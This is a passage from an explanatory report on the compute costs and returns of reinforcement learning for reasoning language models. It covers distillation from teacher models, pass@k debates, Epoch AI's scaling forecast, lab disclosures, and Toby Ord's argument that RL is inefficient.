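These scores are rough. AIME 2024 has 30 problems (two exams of 15), so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The two teams' scores for the same starting model, 16.7% and 26.7%, differ by three problems.

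Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples had such a large effect because the trillions of tokens in the model's pretraining data already contained a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning merely activated the ability. This fits their finding that only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct, since the model seems to have learned a way of working from them despite the wrong answers. But 1,000 examples weren't enough for a model to learn all it could from a teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 800,000 examples from R1, and it scored 72.6%.

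TinyZero, another Berkeley project, used no teacher model. Jiayi Pan, a PhD student, and colleagues ran RL directly on small Qwen base models, using the number puzzle from the game show Countdown, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It cost under $30, which led to headlines such as The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*. Pan's team had reproduced the effect of R1-Zero's training only in a single game, as Pan himself pointed out in remarks quoted by Mindplex. He added that model size mattered even here. The model with 0.5 billion parameters guessed an answer and stopped, while models from 1.5 billion upward learned to search for solutions and check them.

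### Nvidia and Microsoft add reinforcement learning

Two larger projects combined a teacher with RL. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model. According to Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), the company first shrank the model to 253 billion parameters by replacing parts of the network with ones that needed less computation, then trained it on 153 billion more tokens to recover lost performance. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 33 million examples, about 3.9 million of which contained reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. RL came last, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 72 problems per round. Nvidia excluded problems that a smaller model in the family solved at least 75% of the time, and moved from easier to harder problems during training.

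This RL took about 140,000 H100-hours, or $280,000 at $2 an hour, close to what DeepSeek reported for all of R1's post-training. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimated that it used roughly 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to pretrain Meta's original model. If Nvidia's chips reached only the 2–4% utilisation of R1-Zero's run, the RL used closer to 0.05% of the pretraining compute.

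Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is much smaller, at 14 billion parameters. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe how they fine-tuned the company's Phi-4 on 1.4 million problems with solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini. That model had no RL. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, added 90 updates of it, each with 8 attempts at 64 maths problems. Epoch AI read an average length of about 10,000 tokens off a chart and calculated

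90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

or less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain Phi-4. At 5% utilisation this RL would cost about $450. The fine-tuning, which ran to 16 billion tokens, took more than 30 times as many FLOP.

In the table, GPQA tests PhD-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The scores for Phi-4, o3-mini and Gemini come from Abdin and colleagues, and the others come from *Llama-Nemotron*. The two sources used LiveCodeBench problems from slightly different months.

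| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B-Instruct | 20.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | – |
| Nvidia's model after fine-tuning | 74.6% | 60.4% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (after RL) | 80.8% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Nvidia's teacher) | 79.8% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (fine-tuning only) | 74.6% | 63.1% | 67.1% | 53.8% |
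| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (after RL) | 81.3% | 78.0% | 69.3% | 53.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort (Microsoft's teacher) | 88.0% | 82.5% | 77.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 86.7% | 84% | 69.1% |

Most of the improvement came before any RL. Nvidia's model gained about 55 points on AIME 2024 between the original Llama and the end of fine-tuning, and 6 more from RL. The RL gains were larger on AIME 2025, at 12 points for Nvidia's model and 15 for Microsoft's. Microsoft had finalized its training data before that exam came out, so its model can't have memorized the answers.

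RL helped mainly in the subjects it was used to train. Microsoft used only maths problems for RL, and the model's coding score didn't improve. Abdin and colleagues saw no further gain after 90 updates. They attributed this to the model already being near its ceiling, though they also cut off attempts at about 31,000 tokens.

### What the teachers had already paid for

Part of the saving came from the base model. At 30–40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $56–75 million. Meta paid for that and released the model for free, so Nvidia didn't have to. Nvidia's RL cost half a percent of that amount or less.

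The rest of the savings came from the teacher model. Microsoft's researchers found R1 about as good a teacher as o3-mini on medium effort. Generating the 8.3 billion tokens in Microsoft's fine-tuning set with R1 would have cost about $18,000, at $2.20 per million output tokens. Nvidia later released its whole post-training dataset, so other developers could use R1's solutions for free.

Developers could not fine-tune on a reasoning model's solutions until such a model existed. OpenAI and DeepSeek had to build theirs without a stock of reasoning to copy. A developer that fine-tunes on these solutions pays to generate the tokens but skips the search that made them possible. Epoch AI therefore warned that its figures for the Nvidia and Microsoft models might not be informative about models that advanced the frontier, such as o1 and o3. A model's good scores don't reliably show how much RL its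 developer did, because another company may have done the RL on the model that wrote the solutions.

A teacher's ability also seems to limit how well its student can perform. On AIME 2024, all four models trained by fine-tuning alone scored below their teachers: Sky-T1 at 43.3% against 50.0%, s1 at 56.7% against 60.0%, Nvidia's at 74.6% against 79.8% and Microsoft's at 74.6% against 88.0%. Microsoft's model did beat o3-mini on OmniMath, a larger set of olympiad problems, by 76.6% to 74.6%. *Llama-Nemotron* argues that distillation limits the student and that a lab needs large-scale RL to surpass the teacher. Nvidia's results support this, since its model overtook R1 only after RL.

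With a free base model, a cheap teacher and $280,000 of RL, Nvidia's model passed R1, January's best open-weight model, in April. It didn't reach April's frontier, however, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was already 8 points ahead of it on GPQA and 11 on AIME 2024.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The idea that fine-tuning activates an ability the model already has can also be applied to RL. This matters for the cost argument because a lab with a weak base model could reach the frontier by spending heavily on RL only if RL adds new abilities, rather than just bringing out what is already in the base model.

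Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, the model solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B.

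| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the RL model scores four times as high as the base model. With ten attempts, the base model scores slightly higher, and with 256 it solves both problems almost every time. RL has made the model more reliable on problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B.

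In practice nobody knows p. Researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how likely it is that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 1,001 ÷ 1,820, or 45%.

### Do base models catch up?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and to Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each model with an RL-trained version on six maths benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL versions scored higher at k = 1. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about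 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same for coding problems and problems with images.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed both measures during the run.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
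| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The starting models could solve nearly all the problems that the RL models could. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL version solved 19, all of them also solved by the base model. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, the RL version solved 20, including only one that the base model did not solve.

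Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues filtered out the easily guessed problems and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest that remained. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL version for four of six, but this is a small sample. The coding results are better evidence because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

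It is less clear how much pass@256 should matter to users. A user who asks once cares that accuracy on new problems rose from 10% to 28%, and can't do much with 256 answers without a way to pick out the right one, such as a good set of tests for code.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. This suggests that the student learned abilities from its teacher that it would not have gained through its own RL, and so that the cheap models of 2025 owed even more to their teachers.

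Nvidia researchers replied in ProRL (2025) that RL runs like these stop too early. They trained for longer and reported that their model solved problems its starting model missed no matter how many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues' own data suggest that their run was a narrow test. At 128 problems per update, their 450 updates amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. Over the last 300 updates, pass@1 rose 16 points on those problems but only 3 on new ones, which looks more like memorization than the limit of RL. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k at high k improved, but the base model stayed ahead. They left open whether more RL would eventually overtake it.

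So the finding holds for short runs on small sets of problems, like most of the cheap RL of early 2025, but it's weak evidence about runs a thousand times larger. Researchers were still arguing over it in 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claimed the opposite in its title for RL that follows a curriculum.

### One recipe, different base models

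The same RL training improves some base models more than others. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used TinyZero's code to train two base models of about 3 billion parameters on Countdown. In a typical puzzle, the model must combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first, but after 250 updates with the same training method, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

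The difference seems to come from habits Qwen had before RL began. Its attempts already included checking results and backing out of dead ends, while Llama's rarely did. RL can only reinforce what appears in successful attempts. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same RL brought it level with Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits, while filler text of the same length did nothing. Further pretraining on maths pages selected for these habits also closed the gap. A weakness in a base model can therefore be cheap to repair once someone knows what is missing, at least for one puzzle and a small model.

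*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, reports that RL with random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a popular maths benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for RL with correct scores. Llama and OLMo 2, an open model family, gained little from random scores or got worse.

Random scores carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something already in the model, possibly memorized problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the Qwen base model's starting score was probably too low because the test prompt didn't suit it, so some of the gain may only be the model getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorization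 in the newer Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama or OLMo. Another proposed explanation is that GRPO's clipping step favours what a model already tends to do, such as reasoning in code. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because some later experiments found gains from random rewards in other model families too.

This casts some doubt on the results from the cheap models of early 2025, since Sky-T1, s1 and TinyZero all started from Qwen models. Memorized answers would also inflate a base model's pass@256 score, but they can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' findings, because Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

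*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the base model's role more cleanly. It compares two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one saved during pretraining and one from the later "mid-training" stage, both trained on the same attempts with the same random scores. The outcomes differed, and luck in which attempts were rewarded can't explain why. That leaves the training each checkpoint had received before RL. A lab that copies an RL recipe published for Qwen may get much less out of it on its own base model, even if it spends the same amount.

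## 2025, labs scale up reinforcement learning

The cheap projects of early 2025 relied on models that other companies had already trained. A lab trying to build the best reasoning model had no stronger model to learn from, so it had to find out for itself how much additional RL would help. OpenAI gave the first public sign of how fast RL spending was rising when it launched o3, the successor to o1, on 16 April 2025.

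### Ten times as much as o1

OpenAI's launch presentation included a chart of AIME accuracy against training compute for successive versions of o1 and o3. The final o3 used ten times as much compute as the final o1. The presenters didn't say whether the compute axis included all of a model's training or only the RL.

Epoch AI concluded that the chart's axis almost certainly showed RL compute, for two reasons. First, the first version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on the AIME, twice GPT-4o's score, with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. No model could do that on a ten-thousandth of a normal training budget, which for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be about $530. Second, if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI must have trained a series of o1 models with barely any pretraining, which would make little sense. Copies of one model saved at different points during RL would produce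 a curve like the one on the chart.

In its o3 release post, OpenAI (2025) described "retracing the scaling path—this time in RL" and adding an order of magnitude of training compute. Nat McAleese, a researcher at the company, had already credited o3's improvement over o1 to more RL, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. But OpenAI also reported a tenfold increase in the reasoning the model does when it answers, so o3's better scores don't show how much the extra training contributed by itself.

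### Epoch AI's forecast

In May 2025 Epoch AI asked how long labs could keep increasing RL compute so quickly. OpenAI had released o3 about four months after the full version of o1, which suggested that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. Total compute for the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and was growing about fourfold a year.

Those two rates can't both continue for long, because RL uses the same chips as the rest of training. A lab that uses 1% of its training compute for RL can increase that tenfold without buying more chips, but once RL takes up half, it can grow only about as fast as the lab's total training compute.

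The time this takes depends on where RL started, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Epoch AI argued from its estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, and from Amodei's remark that RL spending was still far below hundreds of millions of dollars, that o3's RL was smaller than the largest training runs but probably not by many orders of magnitude. Suppose it was 10²⁴ FLOP in May 2025 and grew tenfold every four months. It would equal the largest training run after t months, where

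10²⁴ × 10^(t/4) = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

Taking logarithms to base 10 gives

24 + 0.25t = 26 + 0.05t

so t is 10 months.

| Month | RL compute (FLOP) | Largest training run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1% |
| September 2025 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6% |
| January 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 40% |
| March 2026 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

RL compute would catch up with total frontier training compute after 7 months if it grew tenfold every three months, or after 13 months if it grew tenfold every five. Epoch AI thought this would happen "perhaps within a year". Growth in RL compute would then fall from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. If each tenfold increase produces roughly the same improvement, as the AIME curves suggested, an improvement that had taken four months would take 20. Epoch AI therefore thought that progress in reasoning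 models might slow down too.

The weakest part of this forecast is the growth rate, which comes from a single pair of models. The starting point was also shaky, since R1's RL turned out to use only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If o1 had used about that much and o3 ten times more, the lines would meet in September 2026 instead of March. At these rates, a tenfold change in the starting point moves the date by only five months.

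### Reasons to doubt that RL would scale

A lab can have enough chips for a bigger RL run but too few problems to train on. Epoch AI warned that suitable problems were limited and that it might be hard to find, write or generate enough varied ones.

R1-Zero's training run cost about $200,000. The model worked through about 330,000 problems, counting repeats, so it saw each of DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 problems about four times. At the same rate, a lab spending $100 million would go through those problems about 2,000 times, or need 40 million problems to go through four times each. The Qwen model that Yue and colleagues trained was gaining little on new problems by its 29th pass through its training set. A lab could instead spend the money on longer attempts or harder tasks, but it would need tasks where the extra work improves results.

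Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI training, doubted for this reason that a lab could use $100 million for RL at all. If people have to make the tasks by hand, a lab may run out of useful ones and have to stop training early, even with money left. Nesov suggested that the stopping point might depend on the number and quality of the tasks or on the size of the base model. If it depended on the base model, a lab couldn't make up for a weak one by spending more on RL, and the labs with the best pretraining would keep their lead. Nesov also allowed that the base model's size might barely affect how good a fully trained reasoning model became, and nobody outside the labs had the measurements to tell.

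In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a June report for SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ Kourabi (2025) found that labs were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining. They also report that even a small set of problems takes a lot of selection. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs for one stage of RL. Each pair had to be new to the model and as hard as possible but within its reach, and together they had to cover many subjects. Checking a problem's difficulty means running the model on it, so a developer uses computing power on many problems it then throws away.

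Longer tasks also make training less efficient. If an agent takes ten times as many steps and still gets one score at the end, the developer pays for a much longer rollout and gets less training signal from each step.

It was also unclear how far training on maths and code would help with other tasks. The Decoder article reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, said o1 was no better than GPT-4o at subjective tasks such as writing in a good style, and was sometimes worse. If skills don't transfer, a lab has to build new tasks and scoring methods for every field, which makes a broadly capable model much more expensive than a good maths model.

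Epoch AI's last doubt was about research overhead, since experiments use the same chips as the final run. If a lab needed three FLOP of experiments for every FLOP of final RL, for example, its final run could be only a quarter of the size it could otherwise have been.

### What xAI, MiniMax and DeepSeek disclosed

Two months after the forecast, on 9 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained its new model with RL "at pretraining scale". According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), it ran this training on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. xAI said that better infrastructure and algorithms also made the training six times as efficient. To get enough training problems, it expanded its set of checkable problems from mostly maths and code to "many more domains", which it didn't list.

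xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for its previous model, Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. R&D World reported that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed at the launch that the company had used ten times more than any rival, but Ba is unlikely to have known how much OpenAI or Anthropic was using.

"Pretraining scale" could mean the number of chips, the time they ran or the FLOP they performed. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, and warns that xAI's statements are often vague. If RL took half of those hours, it cost about $245 million, which is within the "hundreds of millions" that Amodei had predicted in January.

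If RL took half the chip hours, it would account for less than half the FLOP, because it uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's assumed ranges for utilisation centre on 25% for pretraining and 12.5% for RL. At those rates, RL would have done a third of the total FLOP in half the chip time. To match pretraining's FLOP, it would have needed two thirds of the chip time, at a cost of about $330 million.

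These numbers are rough. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known training run. Doing that much computation in 246 million H100-hours would require 57% utilisation at the usual 16-bit precision, which is implausibly high for a run with so much RL. Either xAI did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

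The Chinese company MiniMax published a far smaller figure in June, $534,700. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that this covered a full RL run of three weeks on 512 H800s. The resulting open-weight model beat the original R1 overall, particularly at software engineering and tool use, but trailed R1's May update in maths and coding competitions.

Like DeepSeek's $294,000, this figure omits the more expensive work that came first. MiniMax had taken an earlier model of its own and continued pretraining it on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning-related text, specifically to prepare it for RL. With 45.9 billion active parameters, that comes to

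6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about $3.9 million at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour. So MiniMax probably spent about seven times as much on improving the base model as on the RL.

MiniMax also lowered the cost of RL by changing the clipping step in GRPO. Rare words reach the clipping limit first, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% already doubles a word's probability. In MiniMax's experiments, the words that hit the limit included "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. GRPO dropped these words from the remaining updates on each batch. MiniMax's version, CISPO, keeps them in the updates but caps their weight. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched the AIME score of DAPO, another improved form of GRPO, in half as many training steps.

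DeepSeek released its next major reasoning model on 1 December (DeepSeek, 2025). In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company argues that the best closed models were pulling away from open ones, partly because open developers had spent too little compute on post-training. DeepSeek's own post-training budget was now more than 10% of its pretraining cost.

A year earlier, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put post-training at 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used for V3. Comparing with V3 exaggerates the increase, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from early R1 models whose training isn't in that total, so R1 is a better baseline.

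| Model | Date | Disclosed training after pretraining | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | about 260,000 GPU-hours (RL only) | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | – | "pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | – | more than 10% |

DeepSeek gave no dollar figure for V3.2. If the 10% refers to the original pretraining of V3, the minimum is about 266,000 H800-hours, or $530,000. That is almost exactly what MiniMax spent and less than twice the cost of R1. The true amount could be much higher. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in six fields, including maths, programming and search, each with large-scale RL. It then distilled them into one model and trained that model for thousands more RL updates. It is unclear from the report whether the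 10% covers all of this training.

DeepSeek dealt with the shortage of tasks largely by generating them with software, and produced more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents. Bigger RL runs also needed new methods to keep them stable. In a model that routes each token through only some of its parameters, for example, the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can route the same token differently. The update then adjusts parameters that weren't used to generate that token. DeepSeek recorded the routes used in generation and reused them in training.

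In DeepSeek's own tests, V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August. V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained only on reasoning, matched Google's new Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it used more tokens. In January, Patel and colleagues had expected that matching a leading model would soon take longer than the four months R1 had needed, but DeepSeek caught up with GPT-5 in about the same time, at least on reasoning benchmarks. However, *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the gap with closed models on complex tasks seemed to be widening.

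### GPT-5 and the question of a shared base model

OpenAI published no such share for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) infers that OpenAI focused on post-training a fairly small model, and that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, so tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new RL methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, so any lab would scale up post-training first. This cost advantage shrinks as the post-training budget grows,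 and it disappears once the two budgets are equal.

Epoch AI also estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, the cost of a model falls from $202 million to $22 million. The estimate is rough, based on limited data, and excludes the cost of experiments. For a lab trying to match an existing model, though, RL would have lowered the cost of the final run during this period.

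Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o, and that post-training and more RL accounted for all of the improvement over 18 months. If so, OpenAI stayed at the frontier during that time without a better base model.

This claim comes from outside analysts, who don't give their evidence for it. OpenAI doesn't say which base model each product uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders guess from a model's knowledge cutoff date and price. Others who tried this suspected that the released version of o3 came from a different, smaller base. It's also unclear what counts as "the same base", since a lab can continue pretraining an old model on new text, as MiniMax did with 7.5 trillion tokens.

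Later figures from OpenAI are consistent with the claim but don't prove it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell only slowly from 2022 until early 2026. New base models only slightly better than the old one would produce the same trend.

Even if Kourabi and Patel are right, OpenAI's success doesn't show that RL can make up for a weak base model, because OpenAI started from one of the best base models of 2024. They also estimate that Google's post-training of Gemini 2.5 Pro probably took less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining at launch. If so, a lab could reach the frontier in 2025 without heavy RL spending, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the world that spring. Kourabi and Patel credit Google's progress especially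 to better pretraining.

### The forecast at the end of 2025

RL compute kept growing quickly, at least at xAI. Grok 4 came out about five months after Grok 3 and used ten times the RL compute, a growth rate within the range Epoch AI had estimated from OpenAI's two models. DeepSeek's disclosed minimum for RL grew much more slowly, by a factor of less than two in almost a year.

The prediction that RL would catch up with total training compute came true early for xAI, if its "pretraining scale" means what it appears to. There is no evidence that it had come true for the other labs by the end of 2025. Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba used around 5% as much compute on RL for Qwen as on pretraining, and they thought Google's share was still relatively small for Gemini 3. DeepSeek's was somewhere above 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic, probably two of the biggest spenders, had published nothing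 that would settle the question. The forecast ran to the middle of 2026, so it could still come true.

Labs short of problems could now buy them. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website replicas at about $20,000 each. That is several million dollars, which is a lot for a university but little for a company that can afford a training run like Grok 4's. xAI's report of smooth gains throughout its RL run also weakened Nesov's doubt. If half of Grok 4's estimated cost went on RL, xAI had spent well over $100 million on it productively. However, the only evidence for those gains is xAI's own report, and xAI was advertising a product.

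No one could yet tell whether growth in RL compute was slowing as predicted, because no lab had published figures for enough successive models. In September 2025, Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, writing that growth at the current rate probably couldn't last "much more than a year". That moved the likely date from the first half of 2026 to the end of that year.

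## Late 2025 to mid-2026, measurements of what extra reinforcement-learning compute buys

Forecasters in 2025 assumed that each tenfold increase in RL compute would bring the same improvement as the last. The cost of that improvement began to matter as RL grew from about 1% of a training bill toward half of it. The labs with the most chips should move ahead if extra RL compute improves models a lot, but a lab with less money can stay close if the gains are small or stop at some point.

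### Toby Ord's case that RL is a costly way to gain capability

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued in a series of essays in autumn 2025 that RL gives a poor return on compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model can learn from in each stage of training. Ord measures this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

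Ord estimates that each token in pretraining gives the model about 3 bits of new information for most of the run. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a half-trained model can already guess much of the text. In RL on a task scored right or wrong, the model receives at most 1 bit of information after generating a whole rollout.

| Training | Tokens per score | Bits per token, at most |
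|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | 3 |
| RL on maths problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

The rollout lengths are Ord's estimates, since the big labs don't publish theirs. Even the 1 bit is generous, because a score carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

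which comes to 0.14 bits at a success rate of 2%.

Ord gives several reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. They are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either stage. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more than 1 bit. One bit about whether the model solved the task is also more useful to users than one bit about the wording of a web forum comment. His best guess is that RL has still worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in depth, at the expense of breadth. For example, DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another.

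The information count doesn't measure test scores, so in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from 20 October 2025, Ord used scores from OpenAI's own charts. In the o1 charts, 100 times more RL compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as compute for answering to produce the same gain. By this rule, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more compute for answering or 10,000 times more RL compute.

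The 10,000 is rounded up. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes

10^(2 × 60 ÷ 33) ≈ 4,300 times more RL

and OpenAI's later chart for o3, where accuracy rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives about 7,400. Ord also found that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. That fits the rule, since o3 had ten times o1's RL compute. GPT-5 likewise needed a third as many tokens as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 had, so that comparison can't test anything.

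Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He cites two estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in thinking. Since RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as thinking compute for the same gain, matching one of those generations would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL. This is the shakiest part of the argument, because it combines two rough conversion rates, one of which comes partly from a study of board games.

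The argument about money depends only on the slope of performance against RL compute. Scaling up RL stops being cheap once it takes a large share of training compute, as Epoch AI had also pointed out.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord judged from xAI's launch presentation that Grok 4 had reached the 100% row, and thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. In October he expected one more jump from a further tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In a November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from increases of 10 or 100 times. He also softened his conclusion, from saying that developers may have lost the ability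 to turn more compute into more intelligence to saying that they may be losing it.

Another essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, examines where the gains of the first reasoning models came from. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably built from it. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Sonnet 3.7 scored 6 points higher when both models used the same number of tokens. Letting it think for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points. Longer thinking therefore accounted for 82% of the total gain on those problems, and for 63% and 92% on two other benchmarks.

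A lab pays for RL once but for longer thinking every time somebody uses the model. If Ord's split is right, the large expense for a reasoning model comes after training, and a lab with cheap RL could still lack the chips to serve the model to users.

### The replies

A lab would still have needed RL to get the 82%. As Ord points out, Sonnet 3.6 could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens, and RL taught its successor to do so. Critics asked whether he would expect a version of Grok 4 without RL to match the real one if it could think for 100 times as long. His exchange rate seems to imply that it would, which hardly anyone believes. RL raises the level at which further thinking stops helping, and a comparison at a fixed number of tokens does not measure this effect. The company may also have changed other things between the two releases, so the 6 points may not all be due to RL.

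Other critics pointed to a gap between Ord's two arguments. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount. If the score in pretraining is a + b × log₁₀ C, the score in RL is

a + b × log₁₀(C ÷ 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀ C

The line starts lower but has the same slope b. Low information per token makes RL need more compute at the start, but it flattens the line only if this disadvantage grows during training.

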